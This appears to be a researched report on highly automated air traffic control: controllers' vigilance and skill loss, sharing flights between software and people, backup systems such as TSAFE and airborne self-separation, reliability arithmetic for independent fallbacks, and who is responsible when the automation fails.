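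In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) recorded electrical activity in the brain through 15 electrodes on each controller's scalp, and a program measured the strength of several brain rhythms linked to alertness. These rhythms differ from person to person, so each controller first watched 15 minutes of highly automated traffic. The researchers asked two questions in the first five minutes and none after that. The program then learned to tell the first five minutes, which the researchers labelled high vigilance, from the last five, which they labelled low.

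In the trial, the program calculated a vigilance score from 0 (low) to 1 (high), averaged over 30 seconds. Every five minutes, the system checked the recent scores. If they were mostly low, it gave work back to the controller, and if they were high, it took the work away again.

| Part of the job | When vigilance is high | When vigilance is low |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting new aircraft | Software | Controller |
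| Conflict predicted within 60 seconds | Software solves it | Software highlights the aircraft and the controller solves it |
| Aircraft off its path or schedule | Software corrects it | Software highlights the aircraft and the controller acts |
| Aircraft the controller has not looked at | No reminder | Software highlights it once it has flown 1.5 nautical miles |
| Questions about the traffic | None | Appear on the display |
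| Area to watch | Standard | Larger |

Fourteen professional Italian controllers each worked two 45-minute runs of simulated traffic around an airport, based on real data from Munich. Each of the two runways handled about 30 arrivals and 15 departures an hour. The automation stayed at its highest level in one run and adapted to the controller in the other.

The adaptive system reduced the time that controllers spent in low vigilance from 60% of the run to 39%. Their vigilance score fell by half between the first and last five minutes with fixed automation, but by only about a fifth with adaptive automation. Eye tracking supported this result, showing that controllers looked at new aircraft sooner in the adaptive run. They also reported slightly more work and less frustration, but neither difference was statistically significant.

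Giving controllers something to do therefore seems to keep them more alert, but it is less clear that this requires measuring their brain activity. Di Flumeri and colleagues did not compare their system with one that returned tasks at random times, although they recommend this comparison and expect random timing to work less well. Controllers would not need to wear electrodes if a simple timetable worked nearly as well.

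The vigilance score should also be treated with caution. "Low vigilance" means that a controller's brain activity resembled that at the end of a dull quarter of an hour. It does not mean that the controller missed a conflict. In a preliminary trial with five controllers, the program told the two periods apart with 82% accuracy (Berberian, Kraemer and colleagues, 2018, *Evaluation Results*). Four of the researchers behind the 2019 paper worked for the company that developed the program, so an independent repeat would be useful.

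MINIMA did not test a takeover. Di Flumeri and colleagues write that they could not measure the controllers' performance because there were no manual actions to measure while the automation was in full control. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *MItigating Negative Impacts of Monitoring high levels of Automation*, a summary of the project, still lists "improved safety and performance" among the benefits. The researchers did script one loss of separation into each run for controllers to prevent, but Berberian and colleagues acknowledge that they had not designed this part of the trial to give statistically significant results. They also suspect that controllers may have intervened less because their instructions sometimes had little visible effect.

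The display software crashed by accident five times during the main runs. The simulated traffic kept moving, and the staff restarted the software within seconds each time. The researchers treated the crashes as a nuisance because they jolted the controllers out of their low vigilance, so they repeated some of the runs and cut others short. The human fallback is meant to handle a sudden failure during a dull period, so a later trial could cause one deliberately and record what the controller does next.

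Heavier traffic would make adaptive automation riskier. When MINIMA's system detects low vigilance, it leaves conflicts that are less than a minute away to a controller it has just classed as inattentive. That may be acceptable at traffic levels that people already handle. In a sector with 45 aircraft, even an alert controller could not take back all the work, so the system would have to return a small part of it and keep resolving the most urgent conflicts.

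Adaptive automation can also work in the opposite direction, by taking on more work when controllers are overloaded. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tested a system that switched on extra automation when brain activity indicated overload, and it reduced workload for 12 student controllers in Toulouse. Such a system could help during a storm, but not when the software itself stops, because the overloaded supervisor then has no automation left to switch on.

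### Displays and shared awareness

A good display could shorten the slowest part of a takeover, when the supervisor works out what each aircraft is doing and what the software had planned for it. Highlighting aircraft that the supervisor has not looked at could help, but people can look at something without thinking about it. *Synergies in the Skies* describes research in which controllers spotted certain conflicts only when they worked without automated support. With automation, they looked at the conflicting aircraft, which an eye tracker would have recorded as seen, but did not analyse the situation further.

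In *The Automation Evolves*, a design study from DLR, Gerdes, Jameel and colleagues propose a second screen that keeps the controller informed about a "digital co-controller", a program that would manage simple traffic without asking for approval. The program would keep a list of the clearances it intended to send and when, and the controller could call up that list if the program could no longer send them.

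The list could be very valuable in a takeover. When the Newark controllers' screens went dark, they still knew what instructions each pilot was following. If the list also included past clearances, it could give a supervisor much of that knowledge.

The design study also sets out what should happen when individual functions fail.

| Function that fails | What replaces it |
|---|---|
| Data link | Radio |
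| Sending clearances on time | The controller sends them, using the list |
| Conflict detection | The controller, with the warning tools in use today |
| Conflict resolution | The controller moves a point on the aircraft's route until the line turns green, which means the path is clear |
| Coordination with other sectors | Controllers, using standard procedures |

Each of these is reasonable by itself, and the designers have divided the software into separate programs so that one can fail while the others continue. But in nearly every row the work falls to the same controller, who would have to do all of these jobs at once if several functions failed together. The controller would also need the list of clearances after the digital co-controller had stopped, but gets that list through the co-controller's own screen.

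Gerdes and colleagues suggest that after a partial failure the position could return to an earlier stage of automation. The earliest stage in their plan uses two controllers and the most automated stage uses one, so returning to the earliest stage is possible only if another qualified person is nearby.

*Synergies in the Skies* proposes that the software and the controller should share their awareness of the traffic. The software would assess the situation itself, including what the controller probably intends to do. It could then point out something the controller had missed, or take on more flights when the controller was busy. The DLR researchers propose traffic complexity as a common measure, an idea they also find in an earlier project called AISA. If the software and the controller rate the same situations as difficult, they have some basis for dividing the work. The paper develops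 a model and applies it to an example conflict, but does not test whether the model helps controllers.

Shared awareness would probably help most before a failure, by keeping the controller better informed. Once the software stops, the controller can no longer consult its assessment and has only what he or she has already taken in. The DLR researchers warn that if software does all the conflict detection and then partly fails, the controller may take unacceptably long to regain awareness. They therefore prefer to divide the traffic by flight, so that the controller still does every part of the job for some aircraft.

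### Leaving some flights to the controller

*Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) describes two main routes to highly automated control. Designers can automate one function after another for every flight, which gradually turns the controller into a supervisor, or they can automate some flights completely and leave the rest to the controller.

EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which controls traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, is developing the second approach in its ARGOS project. Software would handle routine flights, such as those that cross the area at high altitude and need little attention. Controllers would keep the flights that change altitude several times or may interact with several other flights.

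This deals directly with the causes of lost awareness, because controllers would still make decisions throughout their shift. It may also save more work than asking them to approve the software's solutions. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) point out in *Flight-Based Control Allocation* that checking a proposed solution can take as long as finding one, or longer.

Six working en-route controllers tested an arrangement in which they could pass flights to the software and take them back. The software started with certain flights, but almost all the controllers changed the allocation. Most disliked a version in which the software ran one sector while they ran another, and preferred to divide flights according to how the flights interacted. The controllers found the arrangement acceptable after some experience with it. The software's limited abilities and poor feedback may have made them less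 willing to accept its first allocation.

To allocate flights sensibly, the software needs to identify the simple ones. De Rooij showed controllers pictures of real traffic, each with one extra flight added, and asked how complex that flight was. The controllers' ratings differed, but they reliably identified the simplest and most complex flights. Their ratings depended most on whether a flight might come close to others. The software could therefore probably use one set of rules for all controllers.

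The thesis ends with a more realistic simulation that compared two ways of sharing traffic between the controller and the software. Controllers preferred the one based on interactions between flights, which was also slightly more efficient, to the simpler one based on traffic flows. Conflicts between an aircraft handled by the controller and one handled by the software were a recurring difficulty. To reduce them, de Rooij recommends that the software be able to give the same instructions as a controller and follow the same agreements with neighbouring centres.

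These results are encouraging for normal work, but they are mainly about controllers' preferences and efficiency. If the software failed in a very full sector of 60 aircraft, where the controller was handling 15 and the software 45, the controller could have to take over the other 45.

| Who was handling the pair before the failure | Number of pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Controller handled both aircraft | 105 | 6% |
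| Controller handled one and software the other | 675 | 38% |
| Software handled both aircraft | 990 | 56% |

The controller would start with good knowledge of 15 aircraft and recent practice at separating traffic. The other 45 would be the simpler flights, many of them in level cruise. That is a much better starting point than taking over 60 aircraft that software had been managing alone.

Sixty is still far more than the 28 aircraft in Welch's estimate for level traffic with hardly any conflicts. Sharing flights could provide a workable fallback if the total stayed close to what people can control, for instance 15 aircraft for the controller and 8 for the software. The software would then reduce the controller's workload but add little capacity. Maastricht's plan to let ARGOS work unsupervised only in light traffic is consistent with this.

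*Synergies in the Skies* warns that even when controllers are allocated whole flights, some tasks could rarely come up among those flights, leaving them little practice at those tasks. The paper also argues that the software should not take too many flights from the controller, even if it could handle them. An organisation would then have to pay for software capacity it did not use, which may be difficult to defend when there are too few controllers.

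### One controller where there used to be two

DLR is also studying whether a single controller could do the work of today's team of two. Its three-stage plan first gives the team better tools, then replaces the team with one controller who has stronger tools, and finally adds the digital co-controller. *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (Hunger, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) tested the second stage, so the trial did not include the digital co-controller.

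Seven controllers from Germany and Austria worked simulated traffic in one of Maastricht's sectors. They worked in pairs with a system similar to today's, and alone with six additional tools. The tools highlighted conflicts up to five minutes ahead, suggested clear routes, accepted simple requests from neighbouring sectors, showed where traffic would become dense, listed what each aircraft needed before it left the sector, and announced certain events with sounds. In the single-controller runs, every aircraft could also receive common instructions by data link, and the pilots replied about as quickly as they would by voice.

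Traffic was at 40% or 80% of the sector's declared capacity, which is the largest number of aircraft it may accept in a given period. The table gives averages for each 47-minute run.

| Measure | Two controllers, 40% | One controller, 40% | Two controllers, 80% | One controller, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of separation | 0.25 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Aircraft leaving at the wrong altitude | 4.3 | 5.8 | 10 | 9.3 |
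| Share of time spent talking to pilots | 14% | 2% | 22% | 2% |

The single controllers did about as well as the teams, and none of them lost separation. The runs were too few to conclude that one controller is safer than two. Hunger and colleagues think data link made the largest difference, because the controllers had to talk much less. A team of two with data link for every aircraft might have improved as well.

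Each problem in these runs started with one aircraft, which lost data link, climbed or descended at the wrong rate, or had to divert because of a sick passenger. The controller's other tools kept working. The researchers list failure of the support tools as an open question and say their results cannot be extended to 100% of declared capacity.

Their paper cites earlier research that assumed a second controller increases capacity by 60%, which would mean that one person without extra tools can manage 62.5% of a team's traffic. If that is right, a single controller handling 80% of a team's traffic would have 28% too much as soon as the tools failed. Without data link, the controller would also have to talk for at least 22% of the time, up from 2%, while phoning neighbouring sectors as well.

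This trial therefore came close to testing a takeover above manual capacity. The researchers could have switched off the tools halfway through a run at 80% and measured how well the controller coped. Traffic would have been only 28% above the manual limit, but they would have learned more about the human fallback than from another run in which everything worked.

### What practice can preserve

Controllers can lose some of their skill even when they still control aircraft every day. De Rooij and colleagues note that controllers reported a decline in their skills during the COVID-19 pandemic, when there was very little traffic. Those reports are not measurements, but they suggest that controlling light traffic manually does not fully prepare people for heavy traffic.

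This is a problem for Bainbridge's proposal of a short period of manual control in every shift. If a sector normally holds 45 aircraft and a controller can handle 15, managers would have to keep two-thirds of the traffic away during practice. They could schedule practice at night, when fewer aircraft are flying, but then controllers would only practise with night-time traffic. Sharing flights is more practical, because the controller practises during normal work and the sector stays open.

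Controllers can practise with heavier traffic in a simulator without affecting anyone's flight. This can keep them used to scanning a full display, finding the next conflict and giving clear radio instructions. It can also maintain their knowledge of a sector, including where climbing flights usually meet other traffic. An instructor can turn off the automation without warning, which managers cannot safely do in a live control room.

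Training should cover partial failures too, because a supervisor may not realise which safety nets have stopped working, as happened at Überlingen. Supervisors could practise finding out which functions still work and continuing without the rest. Some exercises should give only the symptoms, such as an aircraft not following its displayed path.

No one knows how often people need this practice. The Delft and MINIMA runs lasted less than an hour each, while manual skills may take months or years to fade. An organisation that introduced full automation could measure the decline by giving supervisors surprise tests at different intervals after their last manual work. The tests would need to include people who had never worked as manual controllers, because they may depend on the training most.

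People cannot necessarily learn to control 60 aircraft by practising in a simulator. In the 2007 version of the workload model, 60 aircraft required 640% of a team's time. If training made the team twice as fast at everything, they would still require 320%. More practice would probably have helped the NASA participants who worked by hand with 90 aircraft, but not enough to make that traffic safe.

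Supervisors can usefully practise emptying the sector. They would learn to stop new aircraft from entering, check how long the planned paths remain clear, leave safe flights alone and solve the first few conflicts while other aircraft leave. This is a shorter task than controlling a full sector by hand and needs different habits. For example, a controller's usual wish to keep every flight on an efficient route would get in the way.

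Researchers could also use simulators to measure how much traffic supervisors can safely take over when the software fails. They could start with 20 aircraft, stop the software without warning, and raise the number in later runs until supervisors began to lose separation. The runs should include bad weather and neighbouring sectors that refuse to take more flights. An organisation that wanted to rely on its supervisors as the fallback could then base its traffic limit on what the slowest supervisors managed, rather than on the average.

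## What could replace the person as the fallback?

If a sector holds more aircraft than its supervisor could take over, something else has to keep them apart when the main software fails. The two candidates engineers have studied in detail are a second program on the ground and aircraft that separate themselves. Neither is in service, so the evidence comes from models and simulations.

### A large planner and a small backup

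In NASA's Advanced Airspace Concept, the fallback for the main program is another program. Erzberger calls the main one the Automated Trajectory Server. Each time the radar updates, about every 12 seconds, the server compares the planned paths of all the aircraft in its airspace. When it finds a conflict up to 20 minutes ahead, it works out a new path, sends it to the aircraft by data link and waits for the pilot to accept. It then stores the new path and checks that the aircraft follows it.

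The backup, TSAFE (Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment), runs alongside the main program on separate computers. It looks only three to four minutes ahead and prepares a simple escape manoeuvre, usually a turn or a change of altitude. While the main program is still working on a better solution, TSAFE waits to send its manoeuvre until one or two minutes before the loss of separation. The manoeuvre keeps the aircraft clear of others for about four minutes but does not return it to its route. The main program can use that time to look for a full path. If the main program has stopped, TSAFE sends another manoeuvre before the four minutes run out.

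| Layer | How far ahead it works | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Trajectory Server, on the ground | Up to 20 minutes | Sends a complete new path that rejoins the route |
| TSAFE, on the ground | 3 to 4 minutes | Sends a turn or a change of altitude |
| Collision avoidance system, on board | Less than a minute | Tells the pilots to climb or descend |

Before software can separate aircraft without a controller's approval, engineers have to establish how reliable it is and what its limits are. Erzberger judged in 2004 that nobody could do this rigorously for the main program, which he expected to exceed a million lines of code. TSAFE would need about 20,000 lines, because it only has to prevent a loss of separation in the next few minutes and can ignore schedules and efficiency. Engineers could check a program that small thoroughly enough to certify it.

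Today's alerts can miss a conflict if they predict only that a descending aircraft will level off as cleared, or only that it will keep descending. TSAFE predicts two paths for each aircraft, one continuing its present motion and one following its flight plan, and checks all four combinations for each pair. It also warns when an aircraft is about to level off just above another and would lose separation at once if it didn't. NASA replayed recorded losses of separation through the program and found that it would have predicted them earlier than the existing conflict alert and missed fewer. It raises more false alarms, but Erzberger did not find them a serious problem over such a short period. Its manoeuvres might still fail, since similar last-minute turns caused or failed to prevent about half of the losses of separation in NASA's 2010 simulation.

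The two programs share no software, but both use the same surveillance data and need a working link to the aircraft. Somebody also has to define exactly when control passes from one program to the other. Erzberger called this a crucial design issue and left it open.

Controllers would reroute traffic around storms, manage traffic flow and deal with unusual events. They would no longer be responsible for separating properly equipped aircraft, but they would separate an aircraft by hand if it lost its data link or had another failure on board. Erzberger also has them manage "failure conditions" but doesn't list which ones. If the main program stops, TSAFE takes over separation. If both stop, the design has no other ground system, and the planned paths keep the aircraft apart until the conflict-free window ends.

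### How safe would this design be?

Andrews, Erzberger and Welch (2006) analysed the concept with a fault tree, which works back from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it. They considered four types of fault: those that arise in normal conditions, wrong information sent to an aircraft, an aircraft that cannot follow its instructions, and an interruption of the ground system. They concluded that the design could reach the level of safety expected 20 to 30 years later, provided engineers built in suitable safety features. Describing the analysis as it stood in 2004, Erzberger thought the conflict-free window was one of the most helpful features, because traffic could continue through an interruption with little risk of collision. The estimates came from historical data and, where no data existed, from assumptions about future air traffic control.

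A fault tree becomes unwieldy when it has to include every component. In *Accelerated Monte Carlo Simulation for Safety Analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept*, Thipphavong used repeated random trials instead. Each trial starts with two aircraft that will pass within 100 feet horizontally and 500 feet vertically if nobody acts. Components fail at random during the last eight minutes, while the two ground programs try every 30 seconds to find and solve the conflict. An earlier study ran ten billion of these trials in about 16 hours. Thipphavong split the calculation into smaller simulations, each starting from the failures found in the one before. This took about an hour and gave results within about 10% of the earlier ones.

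The assumed chances of failure vary enormously between layers.

| Event | Assumed probability |
|---|---|
| Main program's resolution function fails | 1 in a million |
| Backup's resolution function fails | 1 in a million |
| Main data link fails to deliver a new path | 4 in 100,000 |
| On-board collision avoidance fails, not counting the transponder and cockpit speaker | 10% per aircraft |
| Pilots fail to see and avoid the other aircraft | 30% |
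| A near-collision becomes a collision | 28% |

With these figures, about three in 100 million of the pairs had a near-collision and one in 100 million collided. Thipphavong converted these rates to one near-collision every 87 years and one collision every 246 years.

In 93% of the near-collisions, the ground system could not locate at least one of the aircraft, so neither the main program nor the backup could resolve the conflict. Simultaneous failures of the two programs' resolution functions hardly contributed. The model therefore suggests that the backup's independence depends more on where it gets its data than on how engineers write its code.

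Thipphavong then changed some of the assumptions.

| Change | Average time between collisions |
|---|---|
| None | 246 years |
| Transponders fail 10 times as often | 157 years |
| Transponders fail 100 times as often | 10 years |
| Pilots fail to see and avoid half the time | 141 years |
| Both ground programs are 20% more likely to miss a conflict | 101 years |

Several layers depend on the transponder, which reports the aircraft's position to the ground, receives TSAFE's instructions and supports the on-board collision avoidance system.

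The last row is more surprising, since a 20% change more than doubles the number of collisions. This is probably because the programs try to detect each conflict up to about 16 times. If each attempt is 20% more likely to fail, the chance that all 16 fail rises about 18-fold. The estimate therefore depends heavily on treating the attempts as independent. A program that misjudges when an aircraft will start its descent may miss the conflict on several attempts in a row for the same reason. The model also assumes that conflicts are as easy to detect for descending aircraft as for aircraft in level cruise, which NASA's simulations contradict.

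Controllers play no part in separating aircraft in the model, so its estimate of 246 years does not depend on a human fallback. That is encouraging for replacing the person. But the model examines one pair of aircraft at a time and assumes that every successful instruction solves the conflict for good, so it cannot show how TSAFE would perform if the main program stopped in a full sector and left it with dozens of aircraft, some already off their routes.

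### Aircraft that separate themselves

A failure of the ground system affects every aircraft it controls. One way to avoid this is to equip each aircraft to keep its own distance from the others. Blom and Bakker (2017) studied such a design, called A3, which uses no air traffic controllers, in *Emergent Behaviour of Trajectory Based Operations Under Very High En-route Traffic Demand*.

Each aircraft broadcasts its position and planned path. Its computer compares that path with those of other aircraft and looks for conflicts up to 10 minutes ahead. The aircraft with farther to go gives way, and its computer finds a path that is clear for at least 15 minutes. If no clear path exists, the computer chooses the one that comes closest to the required distance and broadcasts a flag that gives the aircraft priority, so others make room. When a conflict is less than three minutes away, the priority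 rules no longer apply, and each aircraft involved works out its own turn. The pilots check and carry out every change.

Blom and Bakker simulated this with traffic about three times as dense as in one of Europe's busiest sectors in 2005, and 12.8 times as dense as in Andrews and colleagues' example. Eight aircraft flew in random directions inside a box 62 nautical miles across, which repeated on every side to represent unlimited airspace. In some runs, the wind forecast was wrong by up to 60 knots. Aircraft rarely came much closer than the 5-mile minimum, and the largest wind error reduced their separation by only about a mile, even in the very rare cases.

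The researchers then moved the same programs to the ground and added a planning controller and a tactical controller, who approved the changes. This version did far worse. An independent team redesigned it so that the software sent urgent turns straight to the pilots without waiting for the tactical controller. The software also worked out all the changes before sending any, and sent the most urgent first.

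The redesigned version still had some dangerous cases, typically when a pilot took much longer than the average of 5.7 seconds to respond. Blom and Bakker increased the planned spacing from 5 to 6 miles and had the software check for urgent conflicts every 5 seconds instead of every 15. With these and a few other changes, the results were better than a benchmark based on how often aircraft come within about two-thirds of the minimum today, even with the largest wind error. The airborne version still did better in the rarest cases, although the ground results are less certain there because each simulation takes much more computing.

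Central planning did not make up for the extra messages between the ground and the aircraft, although Blom and Bakker had expected it to. The airborne version also handles a broken transmitter better. If one aircraft stops broadcasting, the others cannot detect it, but it can still detect them and turn away. In the ground version, the central computer loses track of that aircraft and cannot solve its conflicts. To match the airborne version, the simulated ground system needed a failure probability as low as one in 10 million, and an aircraft's transmitter needed one as low as one in 100 million.

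In another test, reported in *Agent-Based Modelling and Simulation of Trajectory Based Operations*, Blom and Bakker (2016) stopped the aircraft from sharing their planned paths, which left mainly the short-term layer to prevent conflicts. Serious failures of separation then occurred about once in every 10 flight hours. TSAFE uses a different method, but the result is a reason to doubt that any short-term backup could keep traffic this dense separated for long. Such a backup would be more credible if it only had to keep aircraft apart for 10 or 15 minutes while the sector emptied.

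The simulations leave out much of what makes the work difficult. All the aircraft fly at the same altitude and speed, so none climb or descend. There are no emergencies, nobody enters a path incorrectly, and every aircraft has the full equipment. Self-separation would still depend on satellite navigation and a shared radio frequency, so it could fail for many aircraft at once.

In the ground version with 17 aircraft, the planning controller would have to approve about three changes a minute, which leaves about 20 seconds per decision. Blom and Bakker thought a well-trained controller could manage that, but their simulated controller always approves the change within 30 seconds. If real controllers did the same at this density, their approval would add delay without adding protection.

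### Ehrmanntraut's case for full automation

Ehrmanntraut argued in *Full Automation of Air Traffic Management in High Complexity Airspace* (2010) that software could run even the busiest en-route airspace if it planned up to two hours ahead as well as solving conflicts. Earlier projects had mostly tried to solve each conflict as it arose, but in busy airspace conflicts form clusters, and solving one can disturb nearby aircraft. Ehrmanntraut's software would reduce conflicts beforehand by adjusting speeds, shifting flights slightly sideways from their routes and reorganising traffic before it reached a bottleneck. In his simulations, speed changes and sideways shifts solved conflicts well even when the predicted paths were uncertain.

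He also argued that full automation could be simpler to build than a system that advises people. Advice has to look sensible to a controller, who then has to pass it on to the pilots, while software that acts by itself can choose any safe solution.

Compared with lower levels of automation, full automation scored best on safety, capacity and growth, and worst on investment, difficulty of transition and jobs. The fallback added a large cost. Ehrmanntraut says the scores were guesses based on expert opinion. He considered three kinds of fallback.

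| Fallback | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers using a less automated system | People can use a familiar way of working | Somebody has to maintain the older system, perhaps at very high cost |
| A second system of the same type | It can do the same work | The same fault may stop both |
| A ground system and an airborne system that back each other up | They work differently, so they are less likely to fail together | The airborne system could hardly do the long-range planning |

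Identical systems failed together in the British outage of 2023. A combination of ground and airborne systems looks like a stronger fallback. Its weakness could be manageable if people stopped new traffic from entering the airspace, since there would soon be fewer flights to plan.

Ehrmanntraut also suggests a simpler arrangement for less complex airspace. An emergency layout could assign altitudes so that traffic flows never cross at the same level, with rules for spacing aircraft before they enter. The traffic could then continue for a while without anyone controlling it. Moving aircraft into that layout after the failure would be difficult, so it would work best if normal traffic already flew in something close to it.

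The thesis does not establish that full automation would work. Ehrmanntraut acknowledges that he could neither fully confirm nor refute his central claim, and he expected automatic conflict solvers to need several more years before operational use. But the thesis does treat the backup as a major part of the system's cost, which makes it harder to assume that a controller can provide it for free.

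### Why independence matters more than a perfect backup

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that the main software fails once in every 10,000 sector-hours, a rate of 10⁻⁴. With 100 sectors each open 10 hours a day, that is about 37 failures a year. If a person recovers from 90% of these failures, the rate of unrecovered failures is 10⁻⁵ per sector-hour. If heavier traffic reduces the person's success rate to 30%, that rate rises to 7 × 10⁻⁵.

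A completely independent backup that fails 1% of the time leaves only 10⁻⁶. But suppose that 10% of the failures disable both systems, for example because they use the same bad data. The backup then gets a chance to help in only 90% of cases, and the unrecovered rate is:

10⁻⁴ × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

| Fallback | Unrecovered failures per sector-hour | Per year in 100 sectors |
|---|---|---|
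| Person who recovers 90% | 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 |
| Person who recovers 30% | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 26 |
| Backup fails 1% of the time and shares no faults | 10⁻⁶ | 0.4 |
| Backup fails 1% of the time; 10% of failures disable both | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 |
| Backup fails 0.1% of the time; 10% of failures disable both | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 |
| Backup fails 1% of the time; 1% of failures disable both | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.7 |

Making the backup ten times as reliable barely reduces the total number of unrecovered failures if one failure in ten still disables both systems. Reducing those shared failures to one in a hundred cuts the total by more than 80%. A backup with 10% shared failures is about as good as a person who recovers 89% of failures, so it would be no improvement in a sector where people could do that well, but it would be much better than a person who recovers 30%.

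An unrecovered failure in this example would not necessarily cause a collision, because many aircraft would not be on conflicting paths and the on-board system would protect most of those that were.

### Eurocontrol's objection

Shorrock and Straeter argue that people will always be necessary because any backup will also fail sooner or later. Duplicate systems can lose the same power supply or contain the same mistake in their specification. Software can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause an accident if the specification is wrong. An automatic monitor could watch for such errors, but it would need monitoring too. Each added layer makes the system more complicated, and Shorrock and Straeter cite the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are to be expected in complex, tightly connected systems.

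The argument is correct that no number of automatic layers can rule out failure, but a person may not be able to deal with the failures that remain. Those are likely to be the hardest ones, such as bad position data that has caused errors in both programs and perhaps on the controller's display.

Shorrock and Straeter themselves supply much of the evidence for this reply. They note that people lose vigilance and skill, that software may hide the early signs of a fault by trying to correct it, and that people who are out of practice may be reluctant to step in. They conclude that designers need to study how people recover from failures and build systems that make recovery possible. That is sensible for any failure a person has time to handle, but for a full sector with a few minutes left, designers would do better to work on making the backup independent and limiting the traffic.

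### What people could still do

People could control how much traffic the automation accepts. The limit should depend on what the fallback can handle, even if the main software could handle more. With a backup like TSAFE, managers might lower the limit when storms approach, a data link is out of service or the backup is down for maintenance. They usually have at least several minutes to make these decisions. Erzberger suggests introducing automation first in a single large sector, for instance above 37,000 feet. This would help because controllers below it would still separate traffic by hand every day.

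People can also handle individual aircraft, such as one with a sick passenger, a failed radio or a crew that cannot follow its planned path. The evidence is best for this kind of takeover, which uses people's ability to talk to a crew and understand a problem that the designers did not foresee. The number of aircraft they take over needs a limit too, because a storm or a data-link fault can cause problems for many at once.

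Deciding when to stop the system is harder. A supervisor may notice that the software keeps mispredicting descents, or that pilots report traffic that the display doesn't show. In a full sector, "stop" should mean closing the sector to new flights, handing separation to the backup and letting the traffic leave. Software should switch to the backup by itself when the main program crashes, because a person would only add delay. The person's judgement is more useful when the program is still running but its results look wrong. Controllers should be able to stop new traffic on suspicion alone, without fear of blame for the delays.

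Some oversight works better over weeks than over seconds. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish oversight of individual decisions from oversight of how a system performs over time. In air traffic control, specialists could review every case in which the backup had to act, look for kinds of aircraft or weather that the software predicts badly, and restrict the software's use until engineers had corrected the problem. This could prevent later failures without requiring anyone to keep 45 aircraft in mind, though it would not rescue aircraft during a failure.

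### Who would be responsible?

Ehrmanntraut describes an "automation-responsibility paradox". As software takes over more of the work, responsibility should shift from the controller to the organisation operating the software. In practice, people tend to hold whoever makes the final decision responsible. But nobody can properly take that responsibility without understanding the situation, and automation makes that harder.

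Gaube and colleagues warn that in other fields, too, badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it. They say that to intervene, overseers must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and skill to act, and an action that can still work in the time available. A controller who receives one aircraft several minutes before a conflict can meet all these conditions, but a supervisor who gets 45 aircraft and two minutes' warning cannot, however well trained. It would be unfair to blame that supervisor for failing to keep the aircraft apart.

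Most of the responsibility for a whole-sector failure should therefore lie with those who made decisions while there was still time. The air navigation organisation chooses the traffic limit and the fallback, and should answer for a limit the fallback could not support. The manufacturer should answer for faults in the software and for what it told the organisation about the software's limits. The regulator is responsible for the standard of evidence it accepted before approving the system. Liability for a particular accident would depend on national law.

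Controllers would still be responsible for the instructions they gave and for the aircraft they had accepted with enough time and information. The organisation can make the division of responsibility clearer by writing down in advance who sets the traffic limit, who may close the sector, and which failures it does not expect a controller to handle.
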